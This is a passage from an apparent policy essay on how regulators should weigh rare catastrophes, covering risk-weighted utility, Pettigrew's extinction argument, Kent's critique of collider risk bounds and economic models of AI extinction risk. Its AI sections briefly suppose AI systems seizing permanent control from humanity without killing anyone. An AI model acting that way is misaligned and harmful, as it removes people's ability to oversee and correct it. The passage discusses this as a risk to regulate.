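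Rheinberger and Treich trace a function's sensitivity to catastrophe to non-separability, which means that people unaffected by a policy can change how it ranks. Adler criticized Fleurbaey's function for this property. Suppose a planner squares the total number of accidental deaths in a country in a year and prefers the policy with the lowest expected score. She must choose between a policy that kills 11 people for certain and one with an even chance of killing 20 or none. If there are no other deaths, the policies score 121 and 200, so she chooses the certain deaths. If another 1,000 people will die in unrelated accidents under either policy, the scores are 1,022,121 and 1,020,200, so she chooses the gamble, though it is hard to see why the unrelated accidents should matter.

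She could avoid this by squaring each accident's death toll separately, but the result would then depend on what counts as one accident, as with salami slicing. Bommier and Zuber's function avoids the problem because anyone whose fate is fixed contributes the same factor to every policy's product, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

Under their function, the fates of people the planner can't affect still influence her choice when those fates are uncertain. Suppose Ernie will die if a coin lands tails, and the planner can decide only whether Ann dies on heads or on tails. A catastrophe-averse planner chooses heads so that Ann and Ernie never die together, although her choice doesn't change Ernie's risk. The objection to considering unaffected people has less force here, because anyone who cares whether deaths coincide has to consider who else might die. A critic who finds that unacceptable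 is rejecting catastrophe aversion itself, not just one formula for it.

### Buchak's theory, which counts each death equally

Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility lets a planner weight worse outcomes more heavily without treating any death as worse than another. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022) illustrates the idea with a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another, she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Under standard expected utility theory, she should take the gamble because it offers 50 species on average. Yet it seems reasonable to choose the 49, even though she values the hundredth species as much as the first.

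To apply Buchak's formula, as Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets it out, the planner ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. She starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each improvement in turn:

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

P₂ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as the second worst, P₃ is the probability of one at least as good as the third worst, and so on. The risk function r rises from 0 to 1 and expresses the planner's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the planner is risk averse, and the formula gives the average utility she would get if she drew an outcome twice and kept the worse one.

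Suppose every death has a utility of −1 and r(p) = p². The remote disaster scores −200,000,000 + 0.999999² × 200,000,000, or about −400. The coin toss scores −400 + 0.5² × 400, which is −300, and the certain loss scores −200. This planner shares Sunstein's priority even though she counts every death equally.

The table converts the scores into the number of certain deaths that each planner would consider equally bad.

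| Rule | Remote disaster | Coin toss | Certain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| N to the power 1.1 | 702 | 213 | 200 |
| N to the power 2 | 200,000 | 283 | 200 |
| Bommier and Zuber, ε = 10⁻⁸ | 639 | 200 | 200 |
| Buchak, r(p) = p² | 400 | 300 | 200 |
| Buchak, r(p) = p^2.58 | 517 | 333 | 200 |

The last row is close to the most risk-averse attitude that Buchak considers reasonable. She suggests that a reasonable person could care five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half, but not much more. Mogensen calculates that r(0.5) is then 1/6, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2.58.

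A risk function of the form pᵏ weights a very unlikely disaster at roughly k times its probability, however many people it kills, so the extra weight never exceeds a factor of k. At 1,000 deaths, the Dutch line sets a frequency limit a thousand times lower than a neutral line of the same height. A risk function that was much steeper near certainty could give rare disasters more weight, but someone would have to justify that particular shape.

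Under Buchak's theory, the boilers and the tank are almost equally bad if the planner considers one district at a time. With r(p) = p², each is about as bad as 0.002 certain deaths a year. The planner doubles the weight of the tank's failure because it is rare, and she also doubles the weight of a boiler death because even one is rare in a single district.

The result changes if she considers a million such districts together. The boilers kill about 1,000 people every year with little variation, while the tanks kill nobody in some years and several thousand in others. Under the theory, the boilers are as bad as about 1,018 certain deaths a year and the tanks as bad as about 1,524. A regulator using the theory would therefore have to choose whether to assess each site separately or the whole country at once, and only the whole-country assessment would noticeably penalize the tanks.

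### The independence axiom

Buchak's theory violates the independence axiom of standard decision theory. The axiom implies that if two options have the same result in some circumstances, that shared result should not affect the choice between them. The economist Maurice Allais devised a test of the axiom in 1953, using lotteries with money prizes. Here is a version with deaths, in which a ticket drawn from 100 determines how many people die under each of four programmes.

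| Programme | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| B | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| C | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| D | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

A planner with r(p) = p² prefers B to A, because B is as bad as 500 certain deaths and A is as bad as 505. She also prefers C to D, because C is as bad as 990 certain deaths and D is as bad as 994. Yet the choice between A and B makes no difference on the first 89 tickets, and neither does the choice between C and D. On the remaining 11 tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. A planner who minimizes expected deaths prefers A to B and C to D.

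Suppose she has chosen B and then learns that the ticket is above 89. A now has a ten in 11 chance that nobody dies. She considers that gamble as bad as about 174 certain deaths, so she would want to switch to A. An official who can reliably predict that she will change her mind has some reason to doubt her original plan.

Mogensen reports that when the lotteries are for money, people tend to choose the options that correspond to B and C. A defender of Buchak can say that B rules out 1,000 deaths, while C and D both leave that outcome very likely. A planner might reasonably give something up for security in the first case but not in the second. Others explain the pattern without giving up the axiom. People may expect to feel regret, for example, or may value the chances themselves, as the philosophers Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley argued in 2019. On these explanations, the outcomes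 include more than the number of deaths.

A planner who squares deaths satisfies the independence axiom, because she gives each outcome a fixed score and takes the average, but she must accept that some deaths count more than others. Under Buchak's approach, the drawback is that results the planner cannot change may affect her choice.

### Choosing a risk attitude for other people

Buchak's theory allows different people to have different risk functions, so a regulator has to decide whose to use. Buchak argues that someone deciding for another person should use that person's risk attitude if it is known, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable attitude, because nobody should be able to fault the choice. If most people prefer chocolate ice cream, that is a good reason to buy it for an acquaintance, but she thinks most people's willingness to take a gamble is not enough reason to take it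 on an acquaintance's behalf when a sizable minority would refuse. Nobody knows the risk attitudes of future people, so she concludes that decisions that mainly affect them, such as climate policy, should be very cautious.

Pettigrew thinks this goes too far, because it would rule out a gamble if there were even a one-in-a-million chance that the person would refuse it. It also seems reasonable to be cautious enough to oppose nuclear power, yet a government may still build reactors if most people think the benefits are worth the danger. He would combine the risk attitudes of everyone affected, give the more cautious ones extra weight, and apply the rule only where somebody could be harmed.

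Pettigrew gives the example of eight hikers, roped together, whose leader must decide without consulting the others whether to climb a dangerous section. If she falls, they all fall. Five would want to go on and three would not, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think a simpler principle explains the case: people have a duty not to expose others to serious risks of harm without their consent. That principle also allows a surgeon to perform a risky but worthwhile operation if the patient has agreed to it, even if the surgeon does not know the patient's attitude to risk. Pettigrew's rule seems to forbid the operation, because the patient might be cautious.

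They also see no good reason to give complaints about too much risk more weight than complaints about too much caution. A planner could instead average all the reasonable attitudes to risk, or prefer one policy to another only when it is no worse under any of them. If the reasonable attitudes range from neutral to averse, the second rule could favor the boilers over the tank when expected deaths are equal. It could not justify even a small increase in expected deaths, because that would be worse under the neutral attitude.

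Respecting people's attitudes to risk may not even support a penalty on disasters. Mogensen argues that to respect them, a planner should apply each person's attitude to that person's own prospects before combining the results. Each resident of the district faces the same one-in-a-million risk from a boiler as from the tank. However cautious she is, she has no reason to prefer one to the other unless she cares how many of her neighbours would die with her. The penalty appears only if the planner adds up the deaths first and then applies a risk attitude to the total.

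Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show how the two procedures can conflict. Ann and Bob both prefer a guaranteed small benefit to a gamble with a 98 per cent chance of that benefit, a 1 per cent chance of a large one and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Both also prefer a 1 per cent chance of the large benefit to a 2 per cent chance of the small one. One policy gives Ann the guaranteed benefit and Bob the 1 per cent chance of the large one. The other gives Ann the gamble and Bob the 2 per cent chance of the small one, so both prefer the first policy. But a single lottery can decide the outcomes of both policies so that, on every draw, they hand out the same benefits and differ only in who gets which. A planner who looks only at the overall pattern of benefits is therefore indifferent.

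Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that a person's attitude to risk does not show what is in her best interest, so other people usually have little reason to defer to it. They say legal proxies and elected representatives may be exceptions. Safety regulators may well be too, since they act for elected governments.

Consent matters whatever the size of the accident. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) objects that standard risk analysis weighs total risks against total benefits and ignores who bears them. He argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by other people, and that, with rare exceptions, only the exposed person's own interest should override it. On this view, anyone who puts a person at risk must justify exposing that person in particular.

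This could be a strong objection to the tank if its owner imposed it on the neighbours while the residents chose their own boilers. But if a landlord installed the boilers without asking, each tenant could make the same complaint. Hansson's argument supports protecting people who have not agreed to a risk, but it does not support giving them more protection against dying in a large disaster than against dying alone.

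### When risk aversion favours extinction

Pettigrew argues that risk aversion can favour human extinction, even though it may seem like a reason to prevent the worst disasters. He is arguing against longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and to make that future good. He models the future as a gamble with four outcomes and measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy human life.

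| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can either lower the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 or raise it by the same amount by funding a peaceful and painless end to humanity. In both cases, the other three probabilities change in proportion. Lowering the probability of extinction adds about a billion years of happy life to the expected value, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one.

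With a risk function of pᵏ, Pettigrew finds that the order reverses when k is above 1.5, so that hastening extinction scores best, doing nothing comes next and preventing extinction comes last. When k is 1.5, the one-in-100,000 chance of the happy future gets a weight of only about three in 100 million. The one-in-10-million chance of the miserable future gets about 15 in 100 million, nearly five times as much. This level of risk aversion is moderate, well below Buchak's limit of about 2.58. With it, Sheila would prefer 35 new species for certain to an even chance of 100 or none.

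Pettigrew also extends the argument to people who are not risk averse. Most people are risk averse, and he expects that to remain true, so anyone who chooses on behalf of present and future people might have to be cautious too. He does not say that people should work towards extinction. He expects many readers to conclude instead that something is wrong with the longtermist's account of value or with judging acts by their consequences.

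The result holds for any initial probability of extinction when the exponent k is at least 1.5, but it depends on how the futures compare in value. If art, science and other achievements made the happy future more than 2.5 times as valuable, preventing extinction would rank higher at k = 1.5. At k = 1.6, hastening extinction would rank higher even if they made it eight times as valuable.

The argument also depends on some possible future being worse than extinction. Risk aversion leads a planner to avoid the outcome she ranks worst, so it favors protecting humanity only if she ranks extinction worst. A planner who counts only deaths from disasters does rank it worst, and for her risk aversion strengthens the case for preventing it.

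The appeal to other people's attitudes is weaker when the choice affects who will exist. Someone who exists in only some of the possible futures has no overall prospect for her attitude to apply to, so Mogensen argues that respect for individuals gives no guidance here. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that a choice can also determine which attitudes people have. In their example, a woman can either have a child now, who is equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, or have a different child later, whose life would certainly be satisfactory. The first child would grow up to be cautious and the second to like risk, so whichever child she has, that child's attitude would favour the other choice.

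Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also find a puzzle in Buchak's theory. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that every civilization becomes a utopia, worth 100 per planet, and a 30 per cent chance that every one becomes a dystopia, worth −100. A planner with the risk function r(p) = p² would reject this gamble, so she would prefer that neither Earth nor a nearby planet had a civilization. She can end humanity now, or end it later with an even chance that new technology will let her prevent civilization on the other planet too. By her own standards waiting can only help, yet it scores −15.5 and immediate extinction scores −2. Waiting scores lower because the possibility of preventing both civilizations adds a middling outcome, worth 0, which takes more weight away from the best outcome than from the worst.

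Even someone who accepts the theory and Pettigrew's values could reject extinction as a way to avoid a miserable future. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to replace a given chance of misery with an equal chance of a good or middling future than with an equal chance of extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest working directly against dangers such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. They also doubt that humanity could end peacefully, because a voluntary end would require everyone to stop having children. The remaining methods, such as building terrible weapons or rushing towards advanced AI, could make a long miserable future more likely, since a war might cause great suffering without killing everyone and an AI might take control from humanity without ending it.

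## The case for counting what is lost beyond the deaths, including extinction

A regulator who counts every death equally can still treat a large disaster as worse than the same number of separate deaths if the disaster's other losses grow faster than its death toll. An ordinary disaster may also alarm the public, overwhelm hospitals or break up a town. One that killed everyone would also prevent every human life that might have followed.

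### What an accident shows about the next one

In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), the psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued that no function of the number of deaths, including any power of it, can describe an accident's harm to society. They drew on several studies, including their own survey of students. One reason they gave is that accidents are signals of future trouble. People who conclude that a technology is more dangerous than they thought may avoid it, sue its owners or demand costly new rules. How strongly they react depends on what the accident reveals, which may have little to do with how many people it killed.

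Suppose a leak from a tank of toxic gas kills one worker and shows that a valve used on 200 similar tanks can stick. The owners close all the tanks and replace the valves, at £1 million each. At HSE's 2008 figure of £1.65 million for preventing a death, the £200 million bill is equivalent to about 121 deaths. Suppose also that a train crash with a rare but familiar cause kills 50 people and doesn't change anyone's view of railways. The leak costs society more than twice as much as the crash. Raising the number of deaths to a power cannot reproduce that ranking, because one raised to any power is still one.

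The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody, but cleaning up the damaged reactor took 14 years and cost about $1 billion. Regulators also tightened the rules for other American reactors. An accident can also change how people in other countries judge risk. Rheinberger and Treich cite a study which found that, after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, people living near a nuclear plant in China thought an accident at their plant was much more likely and much less acceptable. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody either, but it led to costly precautions at OpenAI. A floor of 50 deaths would exclude most incidents of this kind, however much people learn from them.

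It is less clear that a regulator should count these losses as harm from the accident. The leak did not make the valves faulty, and if it led the owners to replace them before a tank failed and killed a thousand people, it prevented more harm than it caused. If the public overreacts instead, the losses are real, but better information might prevent them at less cost than a stricter safety limit. The signal model also cannot easily replace an exponent, because a regulator who used it would have to forecast how people will interpret a future accident.

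### Hospitals, supplies and communities

Overloaded hospitals are the most obvious reason for harm to grow faster than the size of an accident. In a hypothetical region, hospitals can treat 500 badly injured people at once. A tenth of the people who get treatment die, while half of those who go untreated die.

| Badly injured | Deaths | Increase in deaths for ten times the injuries |
|---|---|---|
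| 400 | 40 | |
| 4,000 | 1,800 | 45 times |
| 40,000 | 19,800 | 11 times |

Between 400 and 4,000 injuries, deaths rise roughly in proportion to the number of injuries raised to the power 1.65. Once the hospitals are full, the exponent falls almost to 1, because nearly everyone else who is injured goes untreated. No single exponent therefore fits the whole range. A complete F-N curve also already includes the extra deaths caused by overload. Overload is a reason to estimate N more accurately, but raising N to a power as well would count those deaths twice.

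Such estimates can be far too low. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, the official count stood at 64 deaths for almost a year. The government raised it to 2,975 after researchers compared deaths in the following months with the number expected in normal times. Long power cuts had closed clinics and stopped medical equipment in people's homes. A regulator who relied on the direct count would have missed nearly all of the deaths, whatever the slope of the risk limit.

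Other losses do not appear in a death toll. In 1972 a coal company's dam failed at Buffalo Creek in West Virginia, killing 125 people and leaving about 4,000 of the valley's 5,000 residents homeless. The authorities moved survivors into trailer camps without keeping neighbours together, and the sociologist Kai Erikson found that many of them suffered as much from losing their community as from the flood. That harm depended more on how many homes the water destroyed and how the authorities rehoused people than on the number killed. There may even be less bereavement when deaths come together, as in Schelling's example of the family on one aircraft.

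Covid-19 gives a rough idea of how economic losses compare with deaths in a very large disaster. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, puts the American death rate at about 0.3 per cent and the loss of economic activity at nearly 4 per cent of GDP. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so the deaths were equivalent to a loss of about $30,000 for each American. With GDP at $85,000 a person, the lost activity came to about $3,400. Counting it would raise the weight of each death by roughly a ninth, far less than the thousandfold increase from a slope of 2 at 1,000 deaths. Some of the activity was also lost because people stayed at home to avoid infection, which prevented more deaths.

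Covid cost the American economy about $1 million per death, whereas Three Mile Island cost $1 billion and caused no deaths. These cases don't support the idea that indirect costs rise steadily faster than deaths, but they are too few and too different to refute it. Covid left power stations, farms and governments working, and a disaster that stopped them could have much larger effects. A cyberattack might stop them while killing few people directly, in which case a limit based on deaths would guard poorly against it.

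Insurers could help improve the estimates. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers could probably estimate the cost of damaged property and interrupted business this way, but they would have more trouble pricing the loss of a community or a functioning government.

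### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 per cent. He thought most people see the greater difference between the first two, but he believed the difference between the last two is much greater. Survivors of the smaller war could rebuild, and humanity might go on for hundreds of millions of years, whereas the larger war would end art, science and moral progress along with human life.

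The size of the difference depends on how many people would otherwise live. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, makes a deliberately crude estimate of 10¹⁷ future lives, assuming that ten billion people are alive at any time, each lives for a hundred years and humanity lasts another billion years. On these figures, the first war kills about ten billion people. Killing the remaining 1 per cent adds only 100 million deaths but prevents 10¹⁷ lives, which makes it about ten million times as bad as the first war. Rendall (2012), in *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, quotes an estimate by Carl Sagan and Richard Turco that extinction would be "something like a million times worse" by this measure.

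This loss makes extinction different in kind from other disasters. A flood that kills a million people also prevents the births of their descendants, but other families continue and the population can recover, which is impossible after extinction.

In practice the jump may be less abrupt than in Parfit's example. If a war killed 99 per cent of people and left the survivors with a one in ten chance of dying out, its expected loss would be a tenth of that from extinction, or 10¹⁶ lives. Some catastrophes could also destroy humanity's future without killing everyone. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, follow other writers in using "existential catastrophe" for any event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, including a permanent collapse of civilization. People who give great weight to the future have the same reason to fear such a collapse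 as extinction.

### The case against giving future people that weight

Someone who never exists cannot suffer, miss anything or complain, so many people conclude that preventing a life harms nobody, however good the life would have been. They can still think extinction is the worst disaster, because it kills more people than any other and ends everything that living people hoped to pass on. But on their view, killing 100 per cent of people instead of 99 per cent is worse only by roughly the badness of the further deaths and the loss of those hopes, and the 10¹⁷ lives that would never happen add nothing. Kent, who does count future lives, admits that it is hard to say who is harmed by their absence.

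Another objection is that if more lives make the world better, then, as Parfit showed, an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than ten billion very happy people. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and he conceded at the end of his book that he had not found a theory that avoided it and also solved the related problems. Rendall, who thinks future lives are the best reason to prevent extinction, tries to avoid it by giving good lives absolute priority over any number of mediocre ones. Because the problem is unsolved, it is risky to base public policy on adding up future lives, but they may still have value.

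On Kent's figures, cutting the probability of extinction by one in a billion is worth 100 million lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government that accepted this kind of calculation would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for minute reductions in risk, and that most voters would refuse. Giving future people less weight does not easily solve this problem. Even if each future life counted for only a millionth of a present one, extinction would still be about ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive.

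Two surveys suggest that voters do not share Parfit's view. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, questioned 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants thought humanity should prevent its extinction, but they did not consider it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left survivors to recover. More of them judged extinction uniquely bad when the species was an animal. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), between 66 and 70 per cent of participants in American and Chinese samples said extinction within a century would be bad, while 21 to 27 per cent called it neither good nor bad. These answers matter to a government that needs public consent, but they are weaker evidence about whether Parfit is right, since most people have probably never thought about the question.

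Preventing extinction can be worth a great deal even to people who reject the weight Parfit gives it. Shulman and Thornley combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 per cent chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war. These imply about a 17 per cent chance that one of them kills at least five billion people. If the danger is constant over time, each American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying this way in the next decade, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only people now alive, already justifies far more spending on prevention. They would let voters decide whether to pay for measures that mainly benefit the distant future, such as refuges from which civilization could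 restart.

Jones reaches a similar result for AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. His baseline model assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction within ten years and that spending could remove half of that risk. The best policy in that case is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even if future generations are given no weight. That figure is sensitive to how effective the spending is, which nobody knows. When the risk is low and spending achieves little, the best policy in the model is to spend nothing.

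### Compton's three in a million

The earliest known limit on the probability of human extinction may not have come from a real calculation. Before Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski and two colleagues analysed the possible reactions and found good physical reasons to rule this out. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test, Enrico Fermi was still jokingly taking bets on the end of the world in the last hours before it.

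In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the atomic bomb project. She reported that he would have stopped the first bomb test if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

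Kent doubts the figure, because Konopinski's report contains no probability and no basis for deriving one. When Kent enquired in 2000, the physicist Hans Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. But Compton never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that Compton did regard three in a million as roughly the highest acceptable risk in wartime. If so, one official had chosen a limit for everyone on Earth, and readers in 1959 did not object.

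### Kent and the collider

Kent was writing about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which the Brookhaven laboratory in New York State was about to start at the end of the 1990s. Some people feared that its collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the matter around it until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without visibly destroying the Moon or large numbers of stars.

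One group calculated from this that the probability of a quick catastrophe during RHIC's ten-year life was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, and called the bound "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. Brookhaven's own reviewers gave a range of bounds, the most cautious of which, about 10⁻⁵, would allow 60,000 expected deaths. These figures are upper bounds, and Kent stresses that the true risk may well have been zero. He asked whether the bounds were good enough to settle the matter by themselves, as both groups had at first suggested.

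Kent thought a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people was unacceptable. Multiplying the two numbers gives 120 expected deaths, and no government would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Anyone who is risk-neutral or risk-averse about catastrophe must regard the small chance of killing everyone as at least as bad. The leader of the European panel called the multiplication "absurd". But anyone who rejects it needs another way to decide how small a risk is acceptable, and neither the panel nor Brookhaven's reviewers had given one. After Kent's criticism, Brookhaven's reviewers withdrew their reassuring language and said that they did not attempt to decide what bound would be acceptable.

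Kent then derived a limit from British radiation rules for nuclear waste, which sought to keep the yearly risk below one in a million for events that would typically kill about five people. Lowering that limit in proportion to the number of deaths gives about 10⁻¹⁵ a year for an event that would kill everyone. Including 10¹⁷ future lives lowers it to 10⁻²². Both limits assume a slope of 1. Kent believes society should be risk averse, which would lower them further.

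The table compares his limits with the British and Dutch lines for chemical sites, extended here to six billion deaths. The regulators never intended their lines to cover so many deaths.

| Basis | Highest acceptable probability of killing everyone |
|---|---|
| Compton, as reported by Buck | 3 × 10⁻⁶ for one test |
| "Asteroid test" | about 10⁻⁹ a year |
| British line, 10⁻²/N | about 2 × 10⁻¹² a year |
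| Kent, present lives only | about 10⁻¹⁵ a year |
| Kent, with future lives | about 10⁻²² a year |
| Dutch line, 10⁻³/N² | about 3 × 10⁻²³ a year |

The asteroid test, which people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed, accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid. Kent objects that one risk does not justify imposing another. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year could hardly defend itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually. Asteroid impacts are also partly avoidable, since governments are studying ways to deflect asteroids.

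Critics told Kent that limits as low as 10⁻¹⁵ would stop many useful activities and did not account for the benefits of research. He partly accepted the second objection, because a discovery might save many future lives, and even a small chance of that could outweigh a risk of 10⁻¹⁵. But to make this argument for RHIC, its supporters would have had to say that the risk was worth taking, and they had instead said that it was negligible.

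### Posner's price

The American judge Richard Posner put a price on extinction instead of setting a limit on its risk. Rendall reports that in 2004 Posner valued the loss at $600 trillion, "very conservatively". This is about $100,000 for each person then alive, or a hundredth of the value US agencies now use for one American life.

At Posner's price, the collider's bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a cost of $12 million over ten years, which might seem reasonable for a major physics experiment. At $10 million a life, it corresponds to $1.2 billion. Kent's 120 deaths and Posner's $12 million describe the same risk, but people react to them in opposite ways. They routinely accept projects that carry some statistical risk to life, but are horrified by an experiment that is sure to kill 120 people. Kent's comparison may be persuasive partly because of that horror at certain killing, which would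 apply to small accidents as well.

A price on risk also lets a large enough benefit justify any risk, whereas a limit rules out some risks whatever the benefit.

### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for the wealth AI might bring. In his simple model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly chance of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, which is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. For an average American, a year of life is now worth about six times annual consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less.

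How quickly it rises depends on the curvature of utility, γ. If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich they are. Society then runs the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accepts a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and society stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the ratio falls to five, below the current value of six, and society should not start at all.

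A second model has a single risk of extinction at the moment of adoption. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, life expectancy doubled | Infinite consumption, life expectancy doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With a γ of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk, because wellbeing is already near its ceiling. That ceiling hardly matters when the benefit is longer life, because extinction takes away years of life and better medicine adds them, so the two trade off directly.

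More concern for the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With a γ of 2 and infinite consumption, lowering the discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does not extend life. If AI doubles life expectancy, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too. Parfit's argument therefore does not guarantee caution in a model where AI brings lasting benefits. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), however, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner find that a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to avoid extinction, and that only unlimited gains in wellbeing could reverse this.

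The γ in these models measures aversion to consumption risk, which is separate from catastrophe aversion. Jones notes that his planner is indifferent between 10 per cent of people dying and a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies. Many people feel that the chance of extinction is worse, and he accepts that their view could lower the cutoffs. He also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, which might be better than adopting it at any of these risks.

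Even Jones's cautious results allow risks that are enormous by the standards of other technologies. A 4.9 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to about 390 million expected deaths, while Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ allows about one expected death every 100,000 years. Most of the gap arises because Jones gives everyone who bears the risk a share of extraordinary gains, whereas Kent starts from rules for nuclear waste, which offers people living near it almost nothing.

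### A separate limit on extinction

A sloped line cannot represent Parfit's view well. To count the extinction of ten billion people as 10¹⁷ lives, the exponent would have to be 1.7. But a disaster that killed 99 per cent of them would then count 98 per cent as much as extinction, so the large gap Parfit saw between the two would disappear. The same exponent would multiply the weight of an accident with 1,000 deaths by 126, although such an accident does not threaten humanity's future. A regulator who cares about future people could instead keep a neutral line for ordinary disasters and add a separate limit for extinction and unrecoverable collapse.

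Such a limit could also cover events that never appear on an F-N curve, such as AI systems taking permanent control from humanity without killing anyone. It would have to apply to all developers together because, as with chemical sites, a limit on each model would not cap the total risk. The risk also accumulates over time. At a constant risk of one in a million a year, humanity would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million years.

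For a disaster that kills everyone at once, the separate extinction limit matters only if it is stricter than the line at eight billion deaths. The British line, extended that far, already allows only about a one-in-a-trillion chance a year, so an extinction limit of one in a million would be far looser. A limit on one technology might also backfire if that technology prevented other catastrophes. An AI that added a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction but removed a 2 in 1,000 chance of extinction from pandemics would break a strict limit on AI while lowering the overall risk of extinction.

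If Ord's estimate for AI is anywhere near right, the choice between these limits hardly matters at present. A 10 per cent chance over a century is about one in 1,000 a year, which is a million times the asteroid test and about a billion times the British line. Someone who believes the estimate can find the risk too high without catastrophe aversion or any concern for future generations. The choice would start to matter only if developers could show that the risk was very small.

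Experience alone cannot show that a yearly risk is below one in a million, because an observer would need about three million years without a catastrophe to be 95 per cent confident of it. Physicists had a longer record in the Moon, which had been exposed to cosmic rays for 4.5 billion years, but even that evidence was easy to misread. On the most cautious assumptions in the first Brookhaven review, if RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon would almost certainly not have survived. If the probability were one in 10,000, they would have made about one, and the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Its survival was therefore poor evidence against a risk of that size. The reviewers had described such a risk as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

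Frontier AI has no natural counterpart that has run for billions of years. A developer would have to rely on arguments about how its models behave, and Kent's companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, calls even a one-in-a-million chance of error in such an argument alarmingly high. A regulator could limit something easier to check, as reactor regulators do with core damage, but would still have to estimate how often it leads to catastrophe.

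Kent proposed that society agree on acceptable bounds on risk before anyone plans a hazardous experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment help judge whether it meets them. He also suggested testing the relevant physics in small experiments before running the full one. At Brookhaven, the reviewers interpreted their own bounds, and Kent believed that the government had relied partly on the first version of their report. As far as he knew, the laboratory did not seek a new authorisation after the reviewers revised the report.

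## What people choose when asked about large and small accidents

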